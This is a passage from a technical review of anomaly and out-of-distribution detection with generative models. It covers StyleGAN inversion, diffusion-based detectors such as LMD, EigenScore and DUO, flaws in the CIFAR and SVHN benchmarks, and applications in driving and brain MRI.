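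The best-known evidence against the premise comes from image editing. StyleGAN, a generator from 2018, turns a random code of 512 numbers into a style code, also of 512 numbers, in a space called W. It normally feeds the same style code to all 18 layers that take one. Early layers set the picture's coarse structure, and later ones add colour and detail up to 1024 × 1024 pixels.

In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) tested which images a StyleGAN trained on human faces could reproduce. They collected 25 pictures, five each of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, and ran a 5,000-step search for a latent code that reproduced each one. The loss combined MSE with differences in the features of VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. Searching for a single code in the latent space W did not give reasonable results. They then allowed a separate code for each layer, an extended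 space called W+, and obtained recognisable, fairly high-quality copies of the cats, dogs, cars and paintings, only slightly worse than those of the faces.

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of freedom that W+ gives the search. First, the layers can receive different codes, so the late layers can render fur or car paint without the early layers having to use the same code. Second, each code can take any value, including values that StyleGAN would never produce from a random code. Training covered neither the mixed codes nor the unusual values.

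Separate codes for all 18 layers contain 9,216 numbers in total, while the image has about 3.1 million colour values, so the generator can't copy every possible image. Its training on faces also mattered, since the search did not produce good copies when Abdal and colleagues gave the network random weights.

They suggest that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. When they blended the codes of two pictures from different non-face classes, the intermediate images showed outlines of human faces. If so, the generator reproduces cars mostly through the layers for colour and texture. That would explain why a generator trained on one subject can also reproduce others, since the search can reuse the edges and surfaces it learned along with faces.

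StyleGANs trained separately on cars, cats and bedrooms gave much poorer copies, even when the car model copied cars and the cat model copied cats. Abdal and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality training images.

### Good copies and high losses

A convincing copy of a cat doesn't prove that a detector would miss the cat. Abdal and colleagues also reported the average loss that remained after the search and the distance between the resulting code and the code of the average face. When the search started from the average face, the results were:

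| Pictures | Remaining loss (scaled) | Distance from average face code |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

Every unfamiliar group had a higher average loss than the faces, so a detector based on this loss might have done well here, but five pictures per group are too few to tell. The experiment shows that a face generator can draw a cat, but it doesn't measure how often a detector would fail.

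Their tests on altered faces are more worrying. A face shifted 140 pixels to the right had a loss of 0.782, higher than the average for cat images. A face with its eyes, nose and mouth removed had a loss of 0.285, lower than the average for ordinary faces, because the generator reproduced the gaps instead of filling them in. In these examples, a threshold that flags the average cat image would also flag the shifted face, and a threshold that flags the face without features would also flag an ordinary face with average loss.

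The distance between codes ordered these cases somewhat better. It was 37.59 for the face without features and 48.56 for the shifted face, and both values fell between the averages for ordinary faces and for cats. Denouden and colleagues had combined reconstruction error with a distance between codes for a similar reason.

The choice of loss also affected the copies. With MSE alone, copies of the car and the painting drifted towards the average face, which is what a detector needs. Adding VGG-16 features to the loss made the copies faithful. A distance that agrees better with human judgement can improve a score, but if the search also minimises that distance, it gets better at copying unfamiliar images.

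### The cost of restricting the search

The obvious remedy is to keep the search near codes that the generator met in training. Since W is part of W+, the smallest error that any code achieves obeys a simple rule:

lowest error in W+ ≤ lowest error in W

This holds for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a restriction can only raise the lowest achievable error on each. The restriction helps detection if it raises the error more for unfamiliar images.

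Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, measured the cost for familiar images. They used 20 real photographs from each of four subjects, with a generator trained on that subject. In half of the searches they added a penalty for unusual codes, computed as a squared Mahalanobis distance. The remaining errors, measured with LPIPS, were:

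| Search | Faces | Cars | Horses | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W+ | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| W+ with penalty | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| W | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| W with penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Restricting the search to W roughly doubled the error on familiar photographs. Faces that the generator had produced had an error of only 0.07 in W, so much of the 0.29 probably arises because no single style code can accurately reproduce some real faces. Wulff and Torralba did not report errors for unfamiliar subjects, so it is unclear whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images grew.

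Higher errors on familiar images cause false alarms if they vary from image to image, and two papers suggest that they do. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found that a generator trained on photographs of churches left out people, cars and fences that appeared in those photographs. An ordinary church with a car outside could therefore get a high error. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports that a GAN copied macaque faces with closed eyes or open mouths poorly until its training set included more varied expressions.

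The search can stop at a code that isn't the best one, so even an image that the generator can produce exactly may get a poor copy. Abdal and colleagues fed their copies back into the search seven times, and each round lost more detail, although after the first round a code that reproduced the input exactly was known to exist.

### Faithful copies and editable codes

People who edit photographs with GANs face a related trade-off. To make a person look older, they find the photograph's code and move it in a direction that corresponds to age, but such directions work well only near the codes used in training. Tov and colleagues call the difference between the image and its copy distortion, and the ease of making realistic changes editability. They compared an ordinary encoder into W+ with one trained to stay close to W. For horses, the restricted encoder had a higher squared error (0.16 rather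 than 0.11), but 93.5% of the answers in a survey of 87 people favoured its copies as more realistic. In one example, the ordinary encoder kept a white horse's saddle but gave the animal an unrealistic head, while the restricted one produced a better head but copied the photograph less accurately.

The restriction need not cost much. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing*, searched with a separate code for each layer but added the penalty

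2 · ‖z − E(G(z))‖

where E is an encoder trained on real images from the familiar domain. The penalty is small when encoding the generated image gives back nearly the same code. On 500 faces, the MSE was 0.030, against 0.026 for an unrestricted search. On 500 towers it was even lower than the unrestricted search's (0.052 against 0.068).

Zhu and colleagues then gave a face generator a picture of a bedroom. The unrestricted search reproduced the bedroom, but the restricted search left the outline of a face visible in its copy. A detector needs this behaviour, and the restriction made copies of familiar faces only slightly worse. But they showed only one bedroom and one cat, without error values, so the result is promising but is not a test of detection.

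In *OCGAN*, Perera and Nallapati (2019) changed the generator instead of the search. They confined codes to a bounded space, looked there for codes that might produce images outside the familiar class, and trained the generator to output familiar images from those codes too. If this works throughout the space, every available code decodes to a familiar image, as Zhou's argument requires.

Later work on editing has mostly tried to avoid the trade-off between copying accuracy and editability. *The Devil is in the Details* (2024) links both to the number of dimensions in the search space, and trains an encoder in a larger space to get both. Some researchers now want generators to handle images from outside their training domain. *High-Fidelity Image Inpainting with Multimodal Guided GAN Inversion* (2025) uses a generator trained on celebrity photographs to fill in missing parts of portraits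 from art, and retrains only the encoder. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) maps images from a new domain into the W+ space of a frozen StyleGAN2, because W+ reconstructs them better. *Improving Generative Adversarial Network Generalization for Facial Expression Synthesis* (2026) still lists weak generalisation beyond the training domain as a limit of inversion methods, but its task is to change facial expressions, which requires more than a close copy.

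### A copied cat or a substituted face

A face generator that receives a picture of a cat may return the same cat, or it may return a plausible human face. Both count as failures to recognise the cat in casual descriptions of the problem, but they call for different scores:

| Score | The copy shows the cat | The copy shows a human face |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | Misses it | Catches it if enough pixels differ |
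| AnoGAN's distance between discriminator features | Misses it | Catches it if the features differ |
| Discriminator's verdict on the copy | May catch it | Misses it |
| Distance of the code from familiar codes | May catch it | Misses it |
| Comparison of what the image and copy depict | Misses it | Catches it |

According to the compression argument, a model trained on faces should reconstruct an unfamiliar image as a face. Even then, pixel error can stay low if the face has similar colours and fills the same part of the frame, just as it can when a 7 replaces a 1. Comparing the content of the two images would help in that case, and some detectors deliberately produce such substitutes using generators conditioned on a label.

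One can also skip the copy and apply the discriminator directly to the test image. On the retinal scans, this gave Schlegl and colleagues an AUROC of 0.72, well below AnoGAN's 0.89. But Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection*, which refines the codes of a GAN that detects malware, that a better copy doesn't guarantee a better detector. Refinement that lowers the errors of familiar images reduces false alarms only if it doesn't lower the errors of unfamiliar ones just as much.

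## Benchmark results for new classes and for new image styles

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained several detectors on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN's house numbers (far-OOD) and CIFAR-100's photographs (near-OOD).

A plain autoencoder with MSE as its score did worse on the house numbers in SVHN than on CIFAR-100, although one would expect the house numbers to be easier to detect. Its AUROC was 0.510 on CIFAR-100, barely above guessing, and 0.025 on SVHN, which means it nearly always gave house numbers a lower error than familiar images. AnoGAN had the same problem, scoring 0.518 on CIFAR-100 and 0.120 on SVHN. Adding Denouden and colleagues' distance between codes to the autoencoder's error didn't fix this, with scores of 0.488 and 0.073.

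### Swapping the two collections

With SVHN as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the same kind of autoencoder reached 0.981. A score that does not depend on training could also achieve this apparently excellent result.

If a detector scored images by file size, and photographs had larger files than house numbers in 98% of pairs, its AUROC would be 0.98 with photographs as the unfamiliar images and 0.02 with house numbers. The two values for such a detector always add up to 1, because swapping the collections only reverses which one should score higher. The autoencoder's values, 0.025 and 0.981, add up to 1.006. Both results seem to occur because house numbers are easier to copy than photographs, whichever collection the network trained on, as in the similar test by Yong and colleagues.

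A perfect detector's two AUROCs would sum to 2. The autoencoder came much closer to that on small grey images. For the pair Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), its two AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.896, so the training images clearly affected the ranking there.

### Three detectors that use diffusion models

Later detectors destroy part of the image's information and let a diffusion model restore it. Liu and colleagues call their version Lift, Map, Detect (LMD). It works as follows:

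1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hide every other square, as on a checkerboard.
2. Let the diffusion model fill in the hidden squares (inpainting). It starts from noise and removes a little at a time. After each step, the method resets the visible squares to the original image with a matching amount of noise, so that the new content has to fit around them.
3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the original and the completed image.
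4. Do this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and take the median distance.

DDPM-OOD, by Graham and colleagues, adds noise to the whole image instead of hiding squares. No single noise level works for every kind of unfamiliar image, so the method restores the image from many levels and combines the errors.

Projection Regret, by Choi and colleagues, tries to cancel the error that comes from the background. It adds noise to the image x and removes it again, which gives a restored image P(x), and then repeats the procedure on P(x). The score is roughly

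distance(x, P(x)) − distance(P(x), P(P(x)))

If a leafy hedge is hard to restore, it should add about equally to both distances, so the subtraction removes its contribution. An object that the model replaced with something familiar should add mostly to the first distance, because the replacement is easy to restore.

The table gives the AUROC of each detector, with the familiar collection named first. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues, the Projection Regret results from Bhuyan, and the DDPM-OOD results from Javid and colleagues. The last column is the sum of the two CIFAR results, which would be 1 for a score that does not depend on the training images.

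| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Sum for the CIFAR pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.025 | 0.510 | 0.509 | 1.019 |
| AnoGAN | 0.120 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 1.028 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 1.175 |
| Projection Regret | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.577 | 1.352 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 1.080 |

The diffusion detectors detect the new image style almost perfectly but are much worse at detecting new classes. Projection Regret does best on CIFAR-100, which suggests that backgrounds account for some of the difficulty with new classes, but most of its advantage disappears when CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection. DDPM-OOD's AUROC of 0.462 probably isn't a true reversal, because with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar test images, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.018 from chance.

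How well the detectors recognize new styles also depends on the training images. Javid and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, as the familiar collection. DDPM-OOD's AUROC on the house numbers was then 0.208, which means it again usually ranked the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the ImageNet ones. LMD still scored well on the house numbers (0.901) but did no better than guessing on close-up photographs of textures (0.486).

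### Filling gaps without knowing the object

LMD's checkerboard mask helps explain why the method misses new classes. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, each square of the grid is 4 pixels wide, and most hidden squares have visible ones on all four sides. The model can fill such a gap by continuing the nearby edges and colours, whether they belong to a horse or a camel. Bhuyan similarly attributes successful inpainting on CIFAR-100 to the visual structure its photographs share with CIFAR-10's.

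Hiding larger areas of the image didn't improve detection, even though the model had to guess more. Liu and colleagues tried six masks, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 stayed between 0.570 and 0.607. The lowest value came from a single square covering the middle quarter of the image. A large gap in a familiar photograph can be filled in many plausible ways, so errors rise for familiar images too. Adding noise instead of masking gave a similar AUROC (0.600).

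The choice of distance mattered much more. Liu and colleagues scored inpainted images with four distances:

| Distance | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.155 | 0.548 |
| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 |

With MSE, LMD has the same reversal on house numbers as an autoencoder, so its success there depends on LPIPS and not on inpainting alone. On CIFAR-100, LPIPS adds only 0.059. SimCLRv2, a network that learned its features from unlabelled photographs, adds more, which suggests that some of the inpainted images did change in content.

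### Two results for LMD on house numbers

Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.821 for LMD on SVHN, far below the original 0.992. They probably didn't run LMD themselves, because all twelve of their LMD values match, to three decimal places, those published earlier in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Shoushtari and colleagues used LMD's official code but trained their own CIFAR-10 diffusion model, with a different training recipe, instead of using the ready-made one from the original study. They also tested on 500 images from each collection instead of the full test sets. The smaller sample can't explain the gap, since it would typically shift an AUROC of 0.992 by only about 0.003.

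The new diffusion model is the more likely cause, although neither paper tests this. Liu and colleagues observed that noise nearly hid the house numbers in their inpainted images. If LPIPS was measuring that noise, a model that leaves less of it would produce a lower score. The two studies agree closely on CIFAR-100 (0.607 and 0.601), where the original model presumably left little noise.

The discrepancy also affects later comparisons. Bhuyan lists LMD's original score of 0.992 on house numbers beside a score of 0.834 on celebrity faces that matches the rerun, so the row appears to combine results from two different diffusion models. LMD reached 0.992 with one particular model, which is no reason to expect the same score with every other model.

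### EigenScore: how many clean images would fit?

EigenScore, the method of Shoushtari and colleagues, considers all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. It measures how widely those candidates are spread instead of how far their average, the denoiser's output, lies from the test image. An exact identity makes this possible with a single denoiser:

spread of the candidates = σ² × J

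Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and J is the matrix that describes how the denoised image changes when the noisy one changes slightly. If a small change to the noisy image changes the denoiser's output a lot, then very different clean images are plausible candidates for the original. EigenScore makes small changes to the noisy image to find the three directions in which these candidates vary most, then adds up the variances along them. It repeats this for 20 draws of noise at several noise levels.

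The example with familiar images at −1 and +1 and an unfamiliar one at 0 shows why this can help. With a noise variance of 1, the averages over all draws of noise are:

| Image | Squared error | Variance of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (−1 or +1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Unfamiliar (0) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Reconstruction error is lower for the unfamiliar image, so it ranks the two images in the wrong order. The variance ranks them correctly because a noisy image near 0 could have come from either side.

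The benefit is similar on real photographs. Shoushtari and colleagues compared the two scores with common settings over twelve pairs of collections, and the average AUROC was 0.652 for denoising error and 0.834 for EigenScore. Javid and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.880 for EigenScore on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, which is far above LMD and DDPM-OOD.

These results need some caution because Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels for their main results separately for each pair of datasets, using 500 unfamiliar images that an engineer wouldn't normally have. Tuning made little difference on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC was 0.884 with tuning and 0.869 with common settings. It made a large difference for CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces, where the AUROC was 0.700 with tuning and 0.448 with common settings. On house numbers, using ten noise levels instead of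 five lowered the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.627.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They infer that a denoiser trained on familiar images must have a larger average error on unfamiliar ones, but they rely on an inequality that compares two denoisers on the same images. A detector compares one denoiser's errors on two sets of images, and Javid and colleagues proved that the error can be smaller on the unfamiliar set when those images are easier to denoise.

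### DUO: two scores from one denoiser

DUO, a detector from Javid and colleagues, measures sensitivity inside the network. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how the responses of one intermediate layer change. It then summarises those changes by their three strongest directions and combines the result with the ordinary denoising error.

To choose the layer without unfamiliar images, DUO rotates and flips familiar photographs and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered photographs from the originals. The altered photographs also help set the weight of each score. For CIFAR-10, the denoising error gets only about a fifth of the total weight. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore and 190.85 seconds for LMD.

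Javid and colleagues also report how each score performs alone. The familiar collection again comes first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Sum for the CIFAR pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising error alone | 0.148 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 1.125 |
| Sensitivity alone | 0.988 | 0.861 | 0.633 | 1.494 |
| Both (DUO) | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 1.533 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 1.522 |

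DUO and EigenScore are practically tied on new classes, since their difference of 0.004 is well within sampling error. DUO has the advantage that it also works on the house numbers.

### Where the information is lost

The first two rows of the table come from the same denoiser. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, its error tends to be lower on the unfamiliar house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, but its sensitivity separates the two collections almost perfectly. The network must therefore have learned something that distinguishes them, which the error score loses by reducing the network's response to the size of one difference. As in the example with −1 and +1, the error can be small even when the denoiser's answer is uncertain.

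The last layers of the network also seem to lose some information. When Javid and colleagues measured sensitivity at the denoiser's output, house numbers scored about the same as familiar images or lower, but at the best intermediate layers they scored clearly higher. Averaging the possible answers into one image may cancel responses that are separate in earlier layers.

They also grouped the intermediate responses to familiar CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters. Changes in the direction to which an image's features were most sensitive tended to move the image into a different cluster. This fits the idea that sensitivity is high when an image falls between familiar groups. However, the clustering algorithm did not use class labels, so the clusters may not match classes such as horses or trucks.

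Sensitivity is much less useful when CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection. Its AUROC was 0.633 on CIFAR-10 and 0.501 on celebrity faces, where the denoising error did better (0.697). The experiments don't show whether a denoiser trained on a hundred classes lacks the information needed to detect unfamiliar images or these scores fail to extract it.

### Overlapping classes and low resolution

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may be too similar for a fair test. Some of their classes are close, such as CIFAR-10's dogs and CIFAR-100's wolves. Bhuyan points out that both datasets contain trucks, and that such overlaps are hard for any detector that estimates how probable an image is. The trucks overlap less than this suggests, because CIFAR-100 has only pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10's official description excludes.

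A simple calculation limits how much overlap can explain. Suppose that a fraction f of the unfamiliar images can't be told from familiar ones and that a detector ranks all the others perfectly. It gets half of the pairs with indistinguishable images right by luck, so its AUROC is

(1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

If one of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes overlapped completely with CIFAR-10, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.995, and if half of them did, it would be 0.75. Overlap alone could explain LMD's AUROC of 0.607 only if about 79% of the CIFAR-100 photographs were indistinguishable from CIFAR-10's. DUO's AUROC of 0.876 rules this out, because a score that high is possible only if at most about 25% are indistinguishable.

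Overlap could matter more when the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-10, because each of its classes makes up a tenth of them. But even if trucks overlapped completely, the highest possible score would be 0.95, so overlap would not explain most of DDPM-OOD's failure.

Low resolution doesn't explain the poor results either. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, but a detector that uses pretrained features reaches 0.976 on CIFAR-100 in Bhuyan's tests, so the images contain enough detail to recognise the new classes.

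Larger images do not reliably help either. Javid and colleagues tested denoisers trained on 256 × 256 pixel images of human faces, with animal faces as the unfamiliar images. LMD's AUROC was 0.485 and EigenScore's was 0.532, while DUO's was 0.999. Liu and colleagues reported 0.991 for LMD with human faces against ImageNet photographs at the same size, though they used only 100 images from each collection. The ImageNet photographs show all kinds of scenes, whereas an animal face fills the frame much as a human face does.

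### Passing a benchmark without recognising content

A high AUROC may also reflect something other than content. For example, a linear test by Wang and colleagues separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.95. The test predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, using a linear formula fitted to familiar images, and subtracts the prediction from the actual value. For a familiar image, the remainders should be uncorrelated. If the remainders in one row correlate with those in the rows above, the formula fits the image poorly and the test flags it.

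This simple test scores within 0.05 of LMD and Projection Regret on house numbers, so their results there are weak evidence that either method recognises content. The label "near-OOD" is little assurance that a benchmark avoids this problem, because papers apply it differently, and Bhuyan counts even the house numbers as near.

TinyImageNet, a collection of small images from 200 ImageNet classes, is another common near-OOD test for CIFAR-10. Its photographs show everyday objects and animals, but shrinking them to 32 pixels may leave artifacts. When TinyImageNet was the familiar collection, Wang and colleagues' linear test detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.92.

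The results for DiffPath, which summarises the path an image follows through a diffusion model's noise levels, are even more suspicious. In the comparison by Javid and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces, DiffPath scored 0.993 on TinyImageNet but only 0.554 on CIFAR-100. A detector that recognised unfamiliar objects should do well on both collections, so DiffPath probably responds to how the TinyImageNet photographs were made.

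The CIFAR pair is a better test in this respect because file size and likelihood together barely help to tell which of the two collections a photograph comes from. Liu and colleagues included a likelihood score corrected for compressed file size, which reached 0.870 on house numbers but only 0.568 on CIFAR-100, and 0.468 on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar collection. Other low-level differences may remain, so DUO's and EigenScore's good results on CIFAR-100 are encouraging but don't prove that either score responds to content.

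### Keeping the image style fixed

Wang and colleagues concluded that standard benchmarks don't necessarily test whether a model captures meaning. They proposed new benchmarks to separate texture from content. The principle is to change what the image depicts while keeping its texture, sharpness and processing the same.

The one-class test on CIFAR-10 comes fairly close to this principle. A network trains on one class, such as frogs, and the other nine count as anomalies. All the images come from the same collection and have the same size. Researchers repeat this for each of the ten classes and average the AUROCs.

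This average has a useful property. For a score that ignores training, the AUROC with frogs as the familiar class and ships as the anomaly, and the AUROC with the roles reversed, add up to 1. The same holds for every other pair of classes, so such a score averages exactly 0.5 over the ten rounds, however strongly it depends on smoothness or contrast. In the comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, the averages were:

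| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.583 |
| Autoencoder with memory | 0.585 |
| AnoGAN | 0.618 |
| Their nested autoencoders with push-and-pull training | 0.717 |

Training on a class thus gave the first three methods only a small advantage over a score that uses no information about that class. The nested autoencoders did clearly better but still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly.

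Some of that advantage may come from backgrounds. Ships usually appear on water, airplanes against the sky, and deer among grass or trees. A network trained on ships could learn to copy water better than grass, and would then flag a deer without having learned anything about the shape of ships. To rule this out, a test would have to show familiar and unfamiliar objects against the same backgrounds.

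## Results from driving, medical imaging and particle physics

In *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on images of empty highways and tested whether vehicles raised the reconstruction error. Their project, by Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, used two driving simulators, which can draw the same kind of road with and without a car.

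### Vehicles on an empty highway

The first simulator supplied 256 empty roads for training, and 100 empty roads and 31 images with vehicles for testing. Most of the vehicles were yellow. Mosin and colleagues then repainted the yellow ones grey, and in a third test they removed all colour and retrained the network. They compared reconstruction error with a score from the code, which measures how far a new code lies outside a boundary drawn around the familiar ones. The AUROC values were:

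| Test images | Reconstruction error | Score from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Yellow vehicles repainted grey | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Everything in greyscale | 0.727 | 0.871 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.965 and 0.703 for the last two reconstruction results.)

Reconstruction error depends partly on an object's colour. Suppose a yellow car has red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the decoder replaces it with grey road at 0.5. The mean squared error over the car is 0.137. In greyscale, the same car has a brightness of about 0.75, so the error drops to 0.0625. A car as grey as the road would add almost no error in colour or greyscale, even if the decoder erased it completely.

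The second simulator drew more detailed scenes, with reflections and shadows. The best network reached an AUROC of 0.993 there, on 48 empty roads and 50 images with vehicles, but the result depended heavily on the design. Without its skip connections, the same network scored 0.332. A smaller network scored 0.525 with skip connections and 0.929 without them. Four other designs, taken from earlier work on self-driving cars, ranged from 0.046 to 0.903. An engineer with no pictures of vehicles to test on would have had no obvious way to choose the best network.

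The score of 0.046 is odd, because adding a car to a road should rarely make the image easier to copy. Either the vehicles hid scenery that was harder to copy, or the two sets of images differed in some other way. The vehicles themselves do seem to have raised the best network's error, since in one image its largest errors fell on a cyclist and a car's rear light.

### Why a uniform scene helps

When all the empty roads look alike, their reconstruction errors vary little, so a small extra error stands out. In the earlier example of a wrongly copied snake, cutting the standard deviation of the familiar images' errors to a tenth would raise the AUROC from 0.62 to above 0.999.

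Real roads are less uniform than simulated ones. Before turning to simulators, Mosin and colleagues tested reconstruction error on KITTI, a collection of photographs taken from a car, and it scored only 0.613. The network reproduced a road with a silver car about as well as an empty road, and it made errors along the edges of trees. Training on only 266 photographs may also have lowered the score.

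A robot that moves through offices and parks sees even more variety. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) trained several detectors on 30 hours of recordings from a robot that a person steered along clear paths. It tested them on 180 ten-second runs, half of which ended in a failure: a black camera image, a blocked path or a moving obstacle close by. Detectors based on reconstruction error struggled with blocked paths that had few visual features, as one would expect if a bare wall or a closed door is easy to copy. One of them also flagged fine texture unrelated to any danger.

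The same variational autoencoder, with the same weights, did better when Wang and colleagues used its penalty for unusual codes instead of its pixel error. Their own method, which builds that penalty into the network that steers the robot, did better still. That network's codes keep mainly the information needed to choose an action. Half of the test runs took place in new kinds of offices and gardens, so many successful runs also contained unfamiliar scenery. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would have raised false alarms on those runs.

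### Bright lesions on brain scans

In medical imaging, the usual aim is to locate a lesion, so a detector trained on healthy scans marks the pixels where a new scan and its reconstruction differ most.

In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) tested whether the network was necessary. They used FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which multiple sclerosis lesions look bright and tumours usually do too. Their method evens out contrast between scans and marks the brightest pixels. They measured success by the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. It is twice the number of pixels that both the detector and the expert marked, divided by the number the detector marked plus the number the expert marked.

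On one collection of multiple sclerosis scans, brightness alone scored 0.431, while f-AnoGAN, the best trained model in that comparison, scored 0.342. On tumours, a transformer that estimates the probability of codes did slightly better than brightness (0.759 against 0.738). The trained models' scores came from earlier papers with somewhat different processing, so small differences mean little. Still, if a detector can't beat a brightness threshold, its score is little evidence that it has learned what a healthy brain looks like.

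Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, explain why detection depends on brightness. Suppose that healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.45 and that the network replaces every lesion with healthy tissue, as in premise 2. A lesion with a brightness of 0.95 then differs from its reconstruction by 0.50, but one with a brightness of 0.50 differs by only 0.05. If slight blurring in the reconstruction causes an error of 0.15 along the edge of a normal structure, the detector gives that edge a higher anomaly score than the second lesion.

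They tested this by drawing discs on healthy scans and using a blurred version of the original as the copy. Detection was much worse for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, which covers most brain tissue. Texture made no difference, as scrambling the pixels inside a disc made it no easier to find than filling it with an even grey of average brightness.

Trained autoencoders with larger codes did slightly better than those with smaller codes when the team gave them the healthy scan to copy, because their copies were sharper. But they did worse when given the scan with the disc, as in real use, because they reproduced the disc as well.

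### Which lesions the detectors miss

Reconstruction error is most likely to miss lesions that are about as bright as their surroundings. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) suggests that in head scans it may suit large haemorrhages but is likely to struggle with ischaemia, a lack of blood supply that changes brightness much less. The 2021 paper by Meissen and colleagues adds that pixel differences can't reliably reveal the shrinking of brain regions in Alzheimer's disease.

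The size of the abnormality also matters. In the 2021 paper's datasets, the average connected tumour region was about 18,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), while the average multiple sclerosis lesion in one dataset was 106 voxels.

The largest comparison is more favourable to reconstruction. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025) trained six methods on nearly 3,000 healthy scans of each of two MRI types and tested them on strokes, tumours and other lesions. Reconstruction methods, particularly those inspired by diffusion models, located lesions best overall, but Dice scores ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65, and the methods missed small or low-contrast lesions more often than other lesions. Adding healthy training scans helped only modestly, so lack of data doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

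### A lesion or a different scanner

A scan can also have a high error because it comes from another hospital. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a variational autoencoder on scans of 653 healthy people and tested it on slices from a tumour collection made with other scanners and settings. Reconstruction error separated the collection's tumour slices from new slices from the training source with an AUROC of 0.92, and its tumour-free slices with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC fell to 0.72 for separating tumour slices from healthy slices from both sources. Matching the brightness of the scans to the training data raised this only to 0.74.

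The 0.84 figure may overstate the scanner's effect, because the tumour-free slices came from patients with tumours, and Frotscher and colleagues argue that such slices hardly count as healthy. But they also found that a change of scanner made most reconstruction methods worse at locating large lesions, while methods that compare a network's features were mostly unaffected. False alarms were also more common in older people and in men.

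Heer and colleagues also tried the penalty for unusual codes, which had worked on the robot. Its AUROC was 0.00 for detecting both MNIST digits and random static, so it ranked practically all of these images as more normal than brain scans. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 1.00 on both. Neither score is therefore reliably better across applications.

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, compared a diffusion model's reconstruction error with a score that needs no reconstruction. Their method adds noise to the image in five steps and records the denoiser's estimates of that noise and how they change between steps. It flags an image if the result is unusual for familiar images, whether too high or too low. The average AUROC over six medical collections was:

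| Score | Unseen classes in the same collection | Images from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| No reconstruction, trained on each collection | 0.778 | 0.983 |
| No reconstruction, trained on one large medical collection | 0.833 | 0.937 |

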